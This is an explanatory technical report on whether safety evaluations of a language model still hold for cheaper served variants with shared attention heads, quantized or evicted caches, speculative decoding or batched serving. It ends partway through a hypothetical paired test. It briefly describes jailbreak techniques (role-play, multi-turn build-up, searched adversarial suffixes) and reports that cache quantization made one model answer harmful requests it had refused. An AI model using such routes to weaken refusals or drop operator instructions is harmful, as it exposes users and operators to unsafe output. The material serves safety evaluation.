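# Whether safety test results carry over to language models altered for cheaper inference

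## What is changed to make decoding cheaper, and what safety tests measure

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting it piece by piece. Before releasing one, developers usually run safety tests on it, such as sending it harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. The model that later answers users may be a version that is cheaper to run. Engineers may have retrained the network so that parts of it share their stored data, or they may run the original network and keep its working data at lower precision. The tested version is the reference model, and the cheaper version is the served variant. Whether the reference model's results hold for the served variant depends on what the engineers changed and what the tests measured.

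### Why decoding is limited by memory

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model processes all the tokens in its prompt in parallel, but it has to generate its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. This process is called decoding, and each step requires a pass through every layer of the network.

Within a layer, attention is the operation that lets the current token draw on earlier ones. The layer multiplies each token's representation by three learned matrices and so obtains three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one (the softmax function does this), and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

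$$o = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$q$ is the query, $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values of all tokens so far, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. An earlier token's key determines how much weight the token gets, and its value determines what the token contributes.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. This saves a great deal of arithmetic, but the processor has to read the whole cache again for each new token.

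Reading the weights (the network's learned numbers) and the cache from memory is the slow part of decoding. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, puts decoding for a single user at about one arithmetic operation per byte read, whereas an Nvidia H100 processor needs about 295 operations per byte before arithmetic becomes the limit. Operators improve the ratio by batching, which means decoding for many users at once so that each reading of the weights serves the whole batch. Batching does not help with the cache, because each conversation has its own keys and values. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, derived the same limit, finding that the ratio of memory access to arithmetic grows like $n/d + 1/b$, where $n$ is the length of the text, $d$ the width of the model's representations and $b$ the batch size. A larger batch reduces $1/b$ but does not change $n/d$.

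The cache hardly matters for short texts and few users. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) reports that one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, reads 436 MB of weights at every step, compared with 2 MB of cache at 512 tokens and 134 MB at about 32,000. For the closely related Llama-3-8B, Singh calculates that cache reads overtake weight reads at a text length of 122,500 tokens for one user, about 3,800 for a batch of 32, and 479 for a batch of 256. These figures come from the model's dimensions, not from timing a server. *HiKV* (2026), which used a modelling tool on long contexts, similarly estimates that the cache accounts for about 20% of memory access with one user and over 90% with 64. A smaller cache therefore helps a company with many simultaneous users much more than a hobbyist with short chats.

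### Attention designs that store less

A layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel with different learned matrices. In multi-head attention, the original design, every query head has its own key head and value head. Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which all query heads share one key head and one value head. The queries still differ, so the heads can weight the earlier tokens differently. In his translation experiment, decoding time fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token, while the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) fell from 26.7 to 26.5 on the development set.

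In grouped-query attention, each group of query heads shares one key head and one value head. It generalizes both multi-query and multi-head attention, since a single group gives the former and as many groups as query heads gives the latter. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *GQA*, along with a way to convert existing multi-head models by averaging their heads and then uptraining them, which means training them further with a small share of the original compute.

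For these three designs the size of the cache follows from a short formula:

cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The formula includes a factor of 2 because the model stores both keys and values. The head dimension is the length of each key or value vector. The number of query heads is not in the formula, so sharing keys and values lets a model keep all its query heads and still store far less. One example is a model with 32 layers, 32 query heads, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit numbers, which occupy 2 bytes each.

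| Design | Key-value heads | Cache per token | Cache at 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention | 32 | 512 KiB | 4 GiB |
| Grouped-query attention | 8 | 128 KiB | 1 GiB |
| Multi-query attention | 1 | 16 KiB | 128 MiB |

The row with 8 key-value heads has the dimensions of Llama-3-8B. Suppose eight users each have a conversation of 8,192 tokens. Their caches together take 32 GiB with multi-head attention, 8 GiB with 8 key-value heads and 1 GiB with one. An H100 reads at most 3.35 TB per second, so reading those caches adds at least 10, 2.6 or 0.3 milliseconds, respectively, to every decoding step. At that rate, reading 8 billion 16-bit weights takes a little under 5 milliseconds.

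The Chinese company DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, in which each layer stores one compressed vector per token and multiplies it by learned matrices to get separate keys and values for each head. The cache also holds a small separate key that carries the token's position (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The formula above does not apply here because the cache size depends on the length of the stored vectors instead of the number of heads. By Singh's count, DeepSeek-V2 stores 576 numbers per layer and token, compared with 2,048 in the grouped-query row of the table. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives whole-model cache sizes at 16 bits of about 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3, 328 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama-3.1 405B, the last two with grouped-query attention.

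### Compressing the cache of an unchanged network

An operator can also shrink the cache without changing the network. Cache quantization stores the keys and values in fewer bits per number, for instance 4 instead of 16. Cache eviction deletes the cached entries of some tokens, usually those a rule predicts will get little attention later. Cache merging combines the cached entries of several tokens into one.

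The memory savings from quantization and eviction multiply, so a 2-bit cache with half its tokens evicted takes one sixteenth of the original space. The speedup again depends on the batch size. For Llama-3-70B with 128,000 tokens of context, Singh derives a speedup of 1.25 times from a 2-bit cache with one user and 4.82 times with 32 users.

Sharing heads and compressing the cache change a model in different ways. Shared heads are part of the network, so a developer has to train a model with them from the start, or convert a finished model and retrain it. Retraining can change every weight, but the converted model's cache remains exact. Quantizing the cache makes the stored values inexact and leaves the weights unchanged. An operator can turn it on in the serving software, perhaps long after the developer finished testing. Most of the direct safety measurements concern compressed caches.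 Because the two methods alter the model differently, a refusal rate from those experiments cannot be used as an estimate for a model with converted heads.

### What current open models use

Grouped-query attention is still common, though many recent models combine it with something else. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the attention designs of eleven leading open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) as of September 22, 2026. Only K2-Horizon uses ordinary grouped-query attention throughout. MiMo-V2.6-Pro uses it in all 70 layers, but in 60 of them each token attends only to a sliding window of recent tokens. Two of the Qwen3.8 models, with 27 billion and 2.4 trillion parameters, have one grouped-query layer for every three layers that compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size state and so need no growing cache.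 Kimi K3 has a similar mix but uses latent attention instead of grouped-query attention, and GLM-5.3 combines latent attention with a selection step that reads only some of the stored tokens. In the survey's wider inventory, such mixed designs went from none of 6 releases in 2022–2023 to 17 of 27 in 2026. The inventory is hand-picked, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

Latent attention has not replaced grouped-query attention in every new model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of Mellum 2, a model with about 12 billion parameters, tried latent attention but found the gain in quality too small to justify the extra training complexity. They used grouped-query attention instead, with sliding windows in some of the layers.

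DeepSeek's newest models build in the kinds of changes that operators make to other models after training. The design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compresses the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, which resembles cache merging but is learned in training. In its successor, several layers share one cache, which is stored in 4 bits. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the part of the cache covering the whole context takes 890 bytes per token.

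A design used from the start of training raises no separate problem for safety results, because the tested model already had it. Llama-3-8B, for example, has always had 8 key-value heads, so any safety test of it was run with them. Results may not carry over when something changes after the test, even something small. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained with its 4-bit cache, but when a server resumes a stored conversation, it rebuilds part of the cache only approximately, by replaying the most recent window of tokens. An exact reconstruction would require replaying as many windows as the network has layers. DeepSeek-AI reports that the shortcut causes a negligible loss of performance, but its effect on refusals would need to be measured separately.

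### What safety tests report

The simplest safety test sends a model harmful requests and records the refusal rate, the share it declines. A judge, which may be a list of keywords, a classifier, another language model or a person, decides which answers count as refusals. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested models with 1,894 prompts, including 840 from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. Their judge, the classifier WildGuard, agreed with a second classifier on 93.0% of answers. That is good agreement, but the choice of judge could still produce a difference of a few percentage points in refusal rate between two versions of a model.

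Other tests disguise the harmful request. The tester may wrap it in a role-play, lead up to it over several turns, or append a string of characters that an automated search has found to work. Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. An automated search fits its string to the weights of the model it runs against, so old strings may fail on a served variant even when a new search would find one that works. A low rate from reused attacks is therefore weak evidence that the variant resists attack.

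Testers also count refusals of harmless requests. Without this count, a served variant that refused everything would look like an improvement. A question about how to kill a process on a computer, for example, sounds violent but is harmless, and a model that refuses to answer it is less useful. XSTest, which supplied 450 of the prompts that Xu and colleagues used, mixes such questions with unsafe ones.

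Separate tests measure whether a model follows system instructions when a user pushes against them. An operator places these instructions at the start of a conversation, for instance to limit the model to discussing banking or to keep certain information private. Their tokens are among the oldest in the cache, and an eviction rule may delete some of their entries. Tests of general instruction-following, such as IFEval, measure a related skill, but a model can format its answers as requested and still give in to a user who contradicts the operator.

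In tests of agent behavior, the model gets a task and tools such as a browser or a command line. Testers record whether it does anything harmful or unauthorized while working on the task. These runs can be long, so the cache grows large, and one different token early on can change the rest of the run.

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do at its best, for example whether it can break into a computer system or give real help with a biological weapon. If an alteration makes a model somewhat worse at programming, it has probably not made it better at hacking, so the old result may still serve as a rough upper limit on the altered model's ability. Refusal tests don't provide a similar limit, because an alteration can make a model both less capable and less likely to refuse.

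### The transfer question

Whether someone can justifiably claim that a result from the reference model also holds for the served variant has to be judged separately for each kind of result. For example, an operator might have good grounds to repeat a finding about dangerous capabilities but none to repeat an attack success rate.

In practice, the checks on a cheaper version often measure quality. Xu and colleagues consider an operator who tracks accuracy and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better), but doesn't test safety at each cache setting. They object that a model can predict harmless text as well as ever while answering requests it used to refuse. With a 4-bit cache, one of their models, Mistral-7B, answered 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, although its perplexity had risen by only 3%. The objection also applies to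 models with converted heads, because perplexity on ordinary text doesn't measure refusals. But the 15.2% figure is for one model with one cache setting, and engineers would have to test a converted model to find out how many refusals it had lost.

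## What the mathematics guarantees about unchanged behaviour

A few methods for cheaper decoding have been proven to give every possible answer the same probability as the reference model does. The two versions therefore refuse equally often and the same attacks succeed on both, so results from any safety test carry over, including tests nobody has run yet. Most changes have no such proof, and their effect on the model's behaviour has to be measured.

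| Class of change | Examples | Weights | Cached keys and values | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact apart from rounding | Paged caches, reordered attention kernels, speculative decoding | Same | Same | Same, up to rounding |
| Approximate, same weights | Cache quantization, eviction, merging | Same | Inexact or missing | No general guarantee |
| Changed weights | Shared heads, latent attention | Different | Different | Same only under special conditions |

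A paged cache keeps the keys and values in small blocks scattered across memory, with a table of where each block is. The model reads the same numbers as before. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on the processor, and attention kernels often go through the earlier tokens block by block instead of all at once. They can do this because the output of attention is a ratio of two sums,

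$$o = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $v_j$ its value. The order and grouping of the terms make no difference to a sum, at least on paper.

Changes in the second class alter the terms themselves. Quantizing the keys changes the attention scores slightly. If no score moves by more than $\delta$, no attention weight changes by more than a factor of $e^{2\delta}$, which is 1.22 for $\delta = 0.1$. This bound covers only one head in one layer. The values also have errors, and every later layer receives a slightly wrong input, so a bound for the whole network soon becomes too loose to be useful.

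Eviction has a similar formula. If the deleted tokens would have received a share $\varepsilon$ of the attention, the output changes by $\varepsilon$ times the difference between the average value of the kept tokens and that of the deleted ones. But an eviction rule has to estimate $\varepsilon$ for future queries. An instruction to keep something private may get hardly any attention during a long harmless conversation, and a great deal once the user asks for the private information. Merging two entries is exact if they have the same key, the merged entry holds the average of their values, and the kernel counts it twice.

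### Why speculative decoding is exact

Speculative decoding uses a small draft model to predict the next few tokens. The large model, called the target, then checks all the predictions in one pass. Since decoding spends most of its time reading memory, checking several tokens takes about as long as generating one. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) used a 77-million-parameter draft model to speed up an 11-billion-parameter translation model. The larger model ran 2.6 times as fast when sampling and 3.4 times as fast with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

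Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities that the target model and the draft model give to token $x$. The draft model proposes a token drawn from $q$, and the server accepts it with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. If the server rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to $\max(0, p(x) - q(x))$, the amount by which the draft model underrated each token.

Token $x$ can come out in two ways. The draft model may propose it and the server accept it, which happens with probability $q(x)\min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = \min(p(x), q(x))$. Adding this up over all tokens gives the overall acceptance probability, $\beta$. Otherwise the server rejects some proposal, with probability $1 - \beta$, and draws $x$ as the replacement. The amounts $\max(0, p - q)$ equal $p - \min(p, q)$ and add up to $1 - \beta$, so the normalizing constant cancels:

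$$P(x) = \min(p(x), q(x)) + (1-\beta)\,\frac{p(x) - \min(p(x), q(x))}{1-\beta} = p(x)$$

Suppose the target would begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, while the draft model would propose each half the time. The server accepts every "Sorry" (50% of cases) and one "Sure" in five (10%). In the other 40%, it rejects "Sure" and always replaces it with "Sorry". The answer therefore begins with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, just as it would with the target alone. Each later token also follows the target's probabilities given the text so far, so the whole answer does too. A draft model without any safety training would cause more rejections and slow the server down, but it would not make the answers more harmful.

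The guarantee applies to the target model as the server runs it. If the target has a 4-bit cache, the output matches that version, not the reference model.

Some faster variants do not preserve the target's distribution exactly. Leviathan and colleagues describe one in which the server multiplies $q(x)$ by a factor below one before the comparison and so accepts more guesses. They estimated that a factor of 0.1 would raise the speedup from 2.5 times to 5 times. No token can then have more than ten times its probability under the target model. Very rare tokens stay rare, but an opening such as "Sure" could go from 1% to 10%, and the same allowance applies again at every later token. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an acceptance test with a tolerance that increases with the target's uncertainty. The test could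 therefore be looser on borderline requests, where the target might either refuse or comply. An operator who reports using speculative decoding should also report which acceptance rule the server applies.

### When heads can share keys and values without loss

Converting a model to shared heads changes its weights, but in principle the converted model could still compute the same function. To see when, it helps to write out one head. In the notation of *Multi head, multi query, and grouped query attention*, $X$ is a matrix with one row per token, and head $i$ has a query matrix $W_{Q,i}$, a key matrix $W_{K,i}$ and a value matrix $W_{V,i}$. An output matrix combines the heads' results, and $W_{O,i}$ is the part of it that belongs to head $i$. Apart from the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$, the head's scores are

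$$X\,W_{Q,i}\,W_{K,i}^\top X^\top$$

Suppose all the heads in a group have key matrices of the form $W_{K,i} = W_K A_i$, with one common matrix $W_K$ and a small square matrix $A_i$ for each head. Then

$$W_{Q,i}\,W_{K,i}^\top = (W_{Q,i} A_i^\top)\,W_K^\top$$

The developer can replace the head's query matrix with $W_{Q,i} A_i^\top$ and cache only the common keys $X W_K$ without changing the scores. For instance, if the second head's keys were always exactly double the first head's, the developer could cache only the first head's keys and double the second head's queries. A similar change to the output matrix works for values. If $W_{V,i} = W_V B_i$, the developer caches $X W_V$ and replaces $W_{O,i}$ with $B_i W_{O,i}$.

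Trained heads almost never meet this condition. The multi-head model in the previous section's table has 32 heads with a head dimension of 128, and its representations have 4,096 numbers. The columns of each key matrix span a 128-dimensional subspace of the representation space, and sharing is exact only if every head in the group uses the same subspace. For a group of four heads, this means that the four key matrices placed side by side, with 512 columns in total, must have rank 128. Matrices that start from independent random numbers have rank 512 with near certainty, and ordinary training does not favour a shared subspace. Some heads' subspaces may overlap enough for a shared matrix to come close, but the conversion is then an approximation.

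Rotary position encoding makes the condition much stricter for keys. Many current models use it to tell the network how far apart two tokens are. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the score of two tokens at distance $t$, a rotation matrix $R_t$ then stands between the query matrix and the key matrix:

$$W_{Q,i}\,R_t\,A_i^\top W_K^\top$$

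To absorb $A_i^\top$ into the query matrix, the developer has to move it past $R_t$. This works at every distance only if $A_i$ commutes with the rotations, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. Each pair of numbers rotates at its own speed, so $A_i$ can only rotate and rescale within each pair. With a head dimension of 128, $A_i$ then has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. The values do not rotate, so the condition on them is unchanged.

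### What averaging does to two heads

The usual conversion, from Ainslie and colleagues, averages the heads' matrices and then retrains the model. A small example shows what averaging alone can do. Suppose there are two tokens and two heads, and each key is a single number. The first head gives the tokens the keys 2 and 0, the second gives them 0 and 2, and both heads have a query of 1. The softmax of 2 and 0 is 0.88 and 0.12, so the first head puts 0.88 of its weight on the first token and the second head puts the same weight on the second token. Averaging makes both keys 1, so both heads then put 0.5 on each token. Changing the queries does not help, because equal keys get equal scores whatever the query is.

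In this case the damage comes from averaging the keys, not from sharing them. If both heads used the first head's keys, 2 and 0, and the second head's query were −1, its scores would be −2 and 0, and it would again put a weight of 0.88 on the second token. Retraining could find such a solution. If there is a third token, whose key is 0 in both heads, this is no longer possible, because one set of single-number keys cannot let one head pick out the first token and the other head the second while both treat the remaining tokens alike. The retrained model must then get the same result another way, perhaps in other layers, or fail to reproduce it.

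This is why there is no guarantee for a model with converted heads. Averaging the heads changes the function the model computes, and uptraining changes it again by adjusting the weights to predict the training text well. Uptraining may restore the model's quality, which has to be tested by experiment, but nothing in the mathematics ensures that the retrained model will refuse the same requests as the original.

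### Rewriting grouped-query attention as latent attention

The conversion from grouped-query attention to latent attention can be exact. *TransMLA* (2025) proves that any grouped-query layer has an equivalent latent-attention layer with the same cache size, and that the reverse is not true.

The conversion treats the cached keys and values as the compressed vector. If the learned matrices that expand this vector copy each stored key and value to the query heads in its group, the layer computes exactly what the grouped-query layer did. Other matrices can give each query head its own key, which grouped-query attention cannot do because the query heads in a group share one key.

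A safety result for the original model therefore holds for the rewritten one, up to rounding. But developers convert models to save memory, and a rewritten model with an equally large cache saves none. A layer with 8 key-value heads stores 2,048 numbers per token, and reducing that to DeepSeek-V2's 576 means discarding most of the dimensions. The theorem no longer applies after that reduction, or after any further training.

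Position encoding causes a problem here too. Servers speed up latent attention with the same algebra as above. As *Multi-head Temporal Latent Attention* (2025) explains, they absorb the key matrix into the query matrix and the value matrix into the output matrix, and compute directly with the stored vector. *Compressed Convolutional Attention* (2025) describes this absorption for attention without position encoding, and notes that latent attention handles rotary encoding with one rotary key shared by all heads. The equal-size rewrite still works because copied keys keep their rotations. Replacing them with a single shared rotary key is a further change to the model that the copying argument does not cover.

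### How far small errors can spread

A change that is not exact can still leave the model's output the same if the numerical errors are small enough. Greedy decoding picks the candidate token with the highest score, called a logit. If every logit moves by less than half the gap between the top two, the choice stays the same. With logits of 12.0 for "Sorry" and 11.6 for "Sure", shifts of less than 0.2 cannot change the choice. When this condition holds at every token of the reference model's answer, the served variant gives the identical answer. An engineer can check this for a given prompt, but only by running both versions on it.

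When the model samples its tokens at random, the right measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose that, after any given text, the next-token distributions of the two versions differ by at most $\varepsilon$. One can then draw the tokens for both versions jointly so that they agree at each step with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The chance that the two answers are still identical after $n$ tokens is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so the probability of any outcome, such as a harmful answer, differs by at most

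$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 500 tokens, the bound is 0.39, so the refusal rate could fall by as much as 39 percentage points even though the difference at each token looks negligible. To guarantee a shift of no more than one point over 500 tokens, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.00002.

The bound of 0.39 is a worst case, but it can be reached. If the served variant had a 0.1% chance of starting harmful text at every token, and the reference model had none, 39% of the 500-token answers would contain harmful text. In practice, errors tend to go in different directions and partly cancel. The bound is also smaller when only a short stretch of text matters. If the first five tokens determine whether a model refuses, the bound for that decision is 0.005. For an agent that writes 20,000 tokens, the bound is practically 1, so it rules out no change in behaviour.

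An engineer could estimate the distance by running the served variant as the draft model for the reference model and counting the rejections. Leviathan and colleagues proved that the probability of rejecting a draft token equals the total variation distance between the draft's and the target's distributions. The rejection rate gives an average distance, but the bound requires the maximum. The average over ordinary text can be low even if the two models differ greatly on a few harmful prompts.

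### Rounding and batch size

Even methods in the exact class do not reproduce a model's answers word for word. Processors keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains how one user's result can depend on other users' traffic, although no information passes between them. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same processor gives the same result every time. But the order in which a kernel adds numbers depends partly on batch size, and a different order can change the rounding. With a large batch, each processor core can add up whole rows alone. With a small one, some cores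 would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. He got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of addition the same at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with these kernels and 26 seconds without them.

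Even an exact cache can also change the rounding. Suppose a kernel handles tokens in blocks of 32 and has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. It needs five blocks if it handles the two sets separately, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, but only four if it handles all 128 together. The sums are therefore grouped and rounded differently. Thinking Machines avoided this by laying out old and new keys together before the attention step and fixing the size of the pieces the kernel splits the cache into.

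A near-tie between two tokens would explain how such tiny differences can change an answer, since the greedy condition above fails when the gap is almost zero. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this explanation for a similar case, in which the same prompt produced different answers when run in different batches. The experiment did not record the gap at the token where the answers first differed, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

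Speculative decoding has the same limitation. In *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) claim that the method preserves the model's output distribution only "within hardware numerics". They point out that a single token changed by rounding can make two greedy answers very different. Their 70-billion-parameter model scored 45.1% on a programming benchmark without the method and 47.0% with it, and they regard these scores as equivalent.

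Batch-invariant kernels do not remove every difference. *DiFR* (2025) points out that they give identical results only on fixed hardware and software, while real services mix several types of processor. It also describes how, in mixture-of-experts models, the batch can change the computation itself and not only the rounding. These models send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If an expert can take only a limited number of tokens at a time, the other requests in the batch can influence which experts a token reaches.

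### Whether batching alters refusals

A change in Feynman's stated birthplace is harmless, but the same mechanism could turn a refusal into an answer. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), a single-author workshop paper, tested this by running the same prompts at batch sizes from 1 to 32, with greedy decoding, on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The label assigned by automatic scoring changed for 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the prompts that tested knowledge and reasoning. One reviewer read 63 of the changed answers and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the scoring program had misread. Correcting for this gives a rate of about 0.16%.

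The rate varied from 0% to 2.39% across a larger set of 15 models, in which responses were scored only automatically. The best predictor of a model's rate was how often its text changed at all between batch sizes, with a correlation of 0.91. Changes towards refusal outnumbered changes away from it by 159 to 81, so batching did not make this set of models less safe overall.

Kadadekar also varied which other requests shared the batch and found no overall effect on safety. However, the test could detect only differences of 4.7 percentage points or more, and he could confirm that the requests had run together in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 answers that changed between safe and unsafe, 28 became unsafe, though 31 is a very small number to judge from.

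His last experiment supports rounding as the cause. On an H100, he reran 55 cases that earlier runs had flagged as unstable. With the standard kernels of vLLM, a widely used serving program, 22 labels changed. With batch-invariant kernels, all the labels and text stayed the same. Because he picked the cases for their instability, 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often refusals change in ordinary use.

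The rates are useful as a noise floor. A reference model compared with itself under a different load can differ on a few answers per thousand, so a similarly small difference between it and a served variant could be noise. The 15.2% of refusals that Mistral-7B lost with a 4-bit cache is far above this level, even allowing for the differences in models and counting method. However, Kadadekar's models were all fairly small, and the noise floor may differ for a very large model spread over many processors.

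Banterhearts has self-published two further reports, neither of them reviewed. *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026) describes the same experiments as Kadadekar's paper and gives the same figures, so it does not count as a replication. *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026) found that safety scores moved by at most 0.4 percentage points when one to eight requests arrived at the same time. But the server queued the requests and ran them one after another, so they never shared a batch.

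In the second report, moving three small models from one serving program to another changed their safety scores by 4 to 25 percentage points. Banterhearts attributes this mainly to the chat template, the text the software wraps around a user's message. The versions also differed in the precision of their weights, and the automatic scoring agreed poorly with a second judge, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, an exact method preserves a model's answers only for the same input, and a different template changes the input.

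## How to measure whether two versions of a model behave alike

Most cheaper versions of a model come without a proof that they are equivalent to the original, so they need to be tested. Comparing the two versions' answers prompt by prompt shows more than comparing their overall refusal rates, because two versions can have the same refusal rate and still refuse different requests. It also detects smaller differences with the same number of prompts.

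### The paired design

In a paired test, both versions answer the same prompts with the same chat template, system instructions and decoding settings, and the same judge labels all the answers. The set-up alone can change a safety score substantially. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that asking the same question in open-ended instead of multiple-choice form changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Gringras scored the two formats by different methods, so the gap comes from the measurement, not a change in the model.

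The limit on answer length also has to be the same for both versions. A model can open with a refusal and then help anyway. A judge that gets only the first 256 tokens, the limit in Xu and colleagues' experiments, would miss any help that comes later.

The tester also runs the reference model a second time to measure how much its answers vary when nothing has changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1-8B twice with the same command on 25,282 test questions, and 1.3% of the scores changed. Using a different processor type, number of processors or serving program changed 2.4% to 2.8% of them. Average accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points in any of these runs.

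Refusals vary as well. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times each with greedy decoding. Depending on the model, between 4.9% and 12.0% of the requests got more than one label across the five runs. This is far more than the 0.16% Kadadekar estimated for changes in batch size, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Larsen's judge could also label an answer "partial", so some of the changes were between a full refusal and a hedged one, and five runs give more chances for a change than two.

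The variation is even larger if the model samples its answers at random. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time. If it refuses in one run, there is a 10% chance that it answers in the next, so comparing the model with itself would show 10% of such refusals lost. To avoid this problem, evaluators can sample each prompt several times on both versions and compare their refusal rates. For Llama-3.1-8B, Larsen found that a single greedy answer had the same label as the majority of five answers in 98.7% of cases. At temperature 1.0, where the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, the figure was 90.3%.

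An operator may have changed the cache, the serving program and the chat template all at once. To find out whether the old safety results still hold, the tester should run the served variant exactly as users get it. If the variant answers a request that the original refused, the tester needs further runs, with one change at a time, to identify the cause. Kadadekar also recommends including ordinary knowledge questions, so the tester can see whether refusals change more than other answers do.

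### Counting lost refusals

The refusal flip rate is the share of the reference model's refusals that the served variant turns into answers:

$$\text{refusal flip rate} = \frac{\text{prompts the reference model refuses and the served variant answers}}{\text{prompts the reference model refuses}}$$

Xu and colleagues call this measure ConditionalFlip. It does not count prompts that the variant newly refuses, so the tester has to report their number separately.

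Two versions of a model can have similar accuracy on a test but get different questions right. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared original models with versions whose weights were stored in fewer bits, using seven question-answering tests. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, yet up to 13.6% of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

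It is surprising that changes from right to wrong answers balance changes from wrong to right, since a multiple-choice question has more wrong options than right ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins than right ones, so a small error changes them more easily. In Llama2-13b with 4-bit weights, 6.1% of the right answers changed, compared with 14.4% of the wrong ones.

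Suppose the original model gets 500 of 1,000 four-option questions right. At roughly these rates, altering it would turn about 30 right answers wrong and change about 72 wrong answers. If 30 of those 72 became right, somewhat more than the third expected by chance, accuracy would stay the same even though 60 scores had changed.

New refusals can offset lost ones in the same way, but how much they do depends on the prompts. If the reference model refuses every prompt, the variant can differ only by answering some of them, which lowers the refusal rate. Offsetting is more likely with a mix of borderline requests, some of which the reference model answers.

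Kübler and colleagues object that Dutta and colleagues overlooked how many answers change without any compression. They also found that the number of changes is a poor measure of damage. Running Llama-3.1-8B with 8-bit weights and arithmetic changed 8.7% of its scores and did not reduce its accuracy. Using an 8-bit cache and 8-bit arithmetic in the attention step changed 9.0% and reduced accuracy by 0.79 points. The refusal flip rate is less open to this objection because it counts only losses, but it still includes ordinary variation, so it needs to be compared with a rerun of the reference model.

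In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) looked for a statistic that would save a lot of testing by predicting changed answers from the models' probabilities. She compared 802 altered copies of 19 open models with the originals. At each position in a fixed text, she recorded whether the most probable token had changed and how far apart the two distributions were. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was close to the average total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05.

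Published comparisons usually give the KL divergence instead, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. It is harder to interpret. If an alteration shifts the logits by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but the KL divergence grows with $\varepsilon^2$. The share of changed tokens is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, and in Felicio's data the conversion factor varied fourfold between models and texts. She also compared pairs of compression methods tested on different models and texts, as someone reading separate reports might. Where their rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%, the method with the smaller KL divergence changed more tokens in 11% of cases, while the method with the smaller total variation distance did so in 1%.

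Felicio's alterations included cache quantization but not shared heads, so her ratio may not hold for a converted and retrained model. She also counted changed tokens rather than changed answers. The change may be from "Sorry" to "Sure", or from one polite phrase to another. Total variation distance can help an engineer decide which variants to examine first, but it cannot replace a test of refusals.

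### Testing for a difference

In a hypothetical test with 520 harmful prompts, the reference model refuses 500 and answers 20. The served variant answers 12 of those 500 and refuses 10 of those 20.

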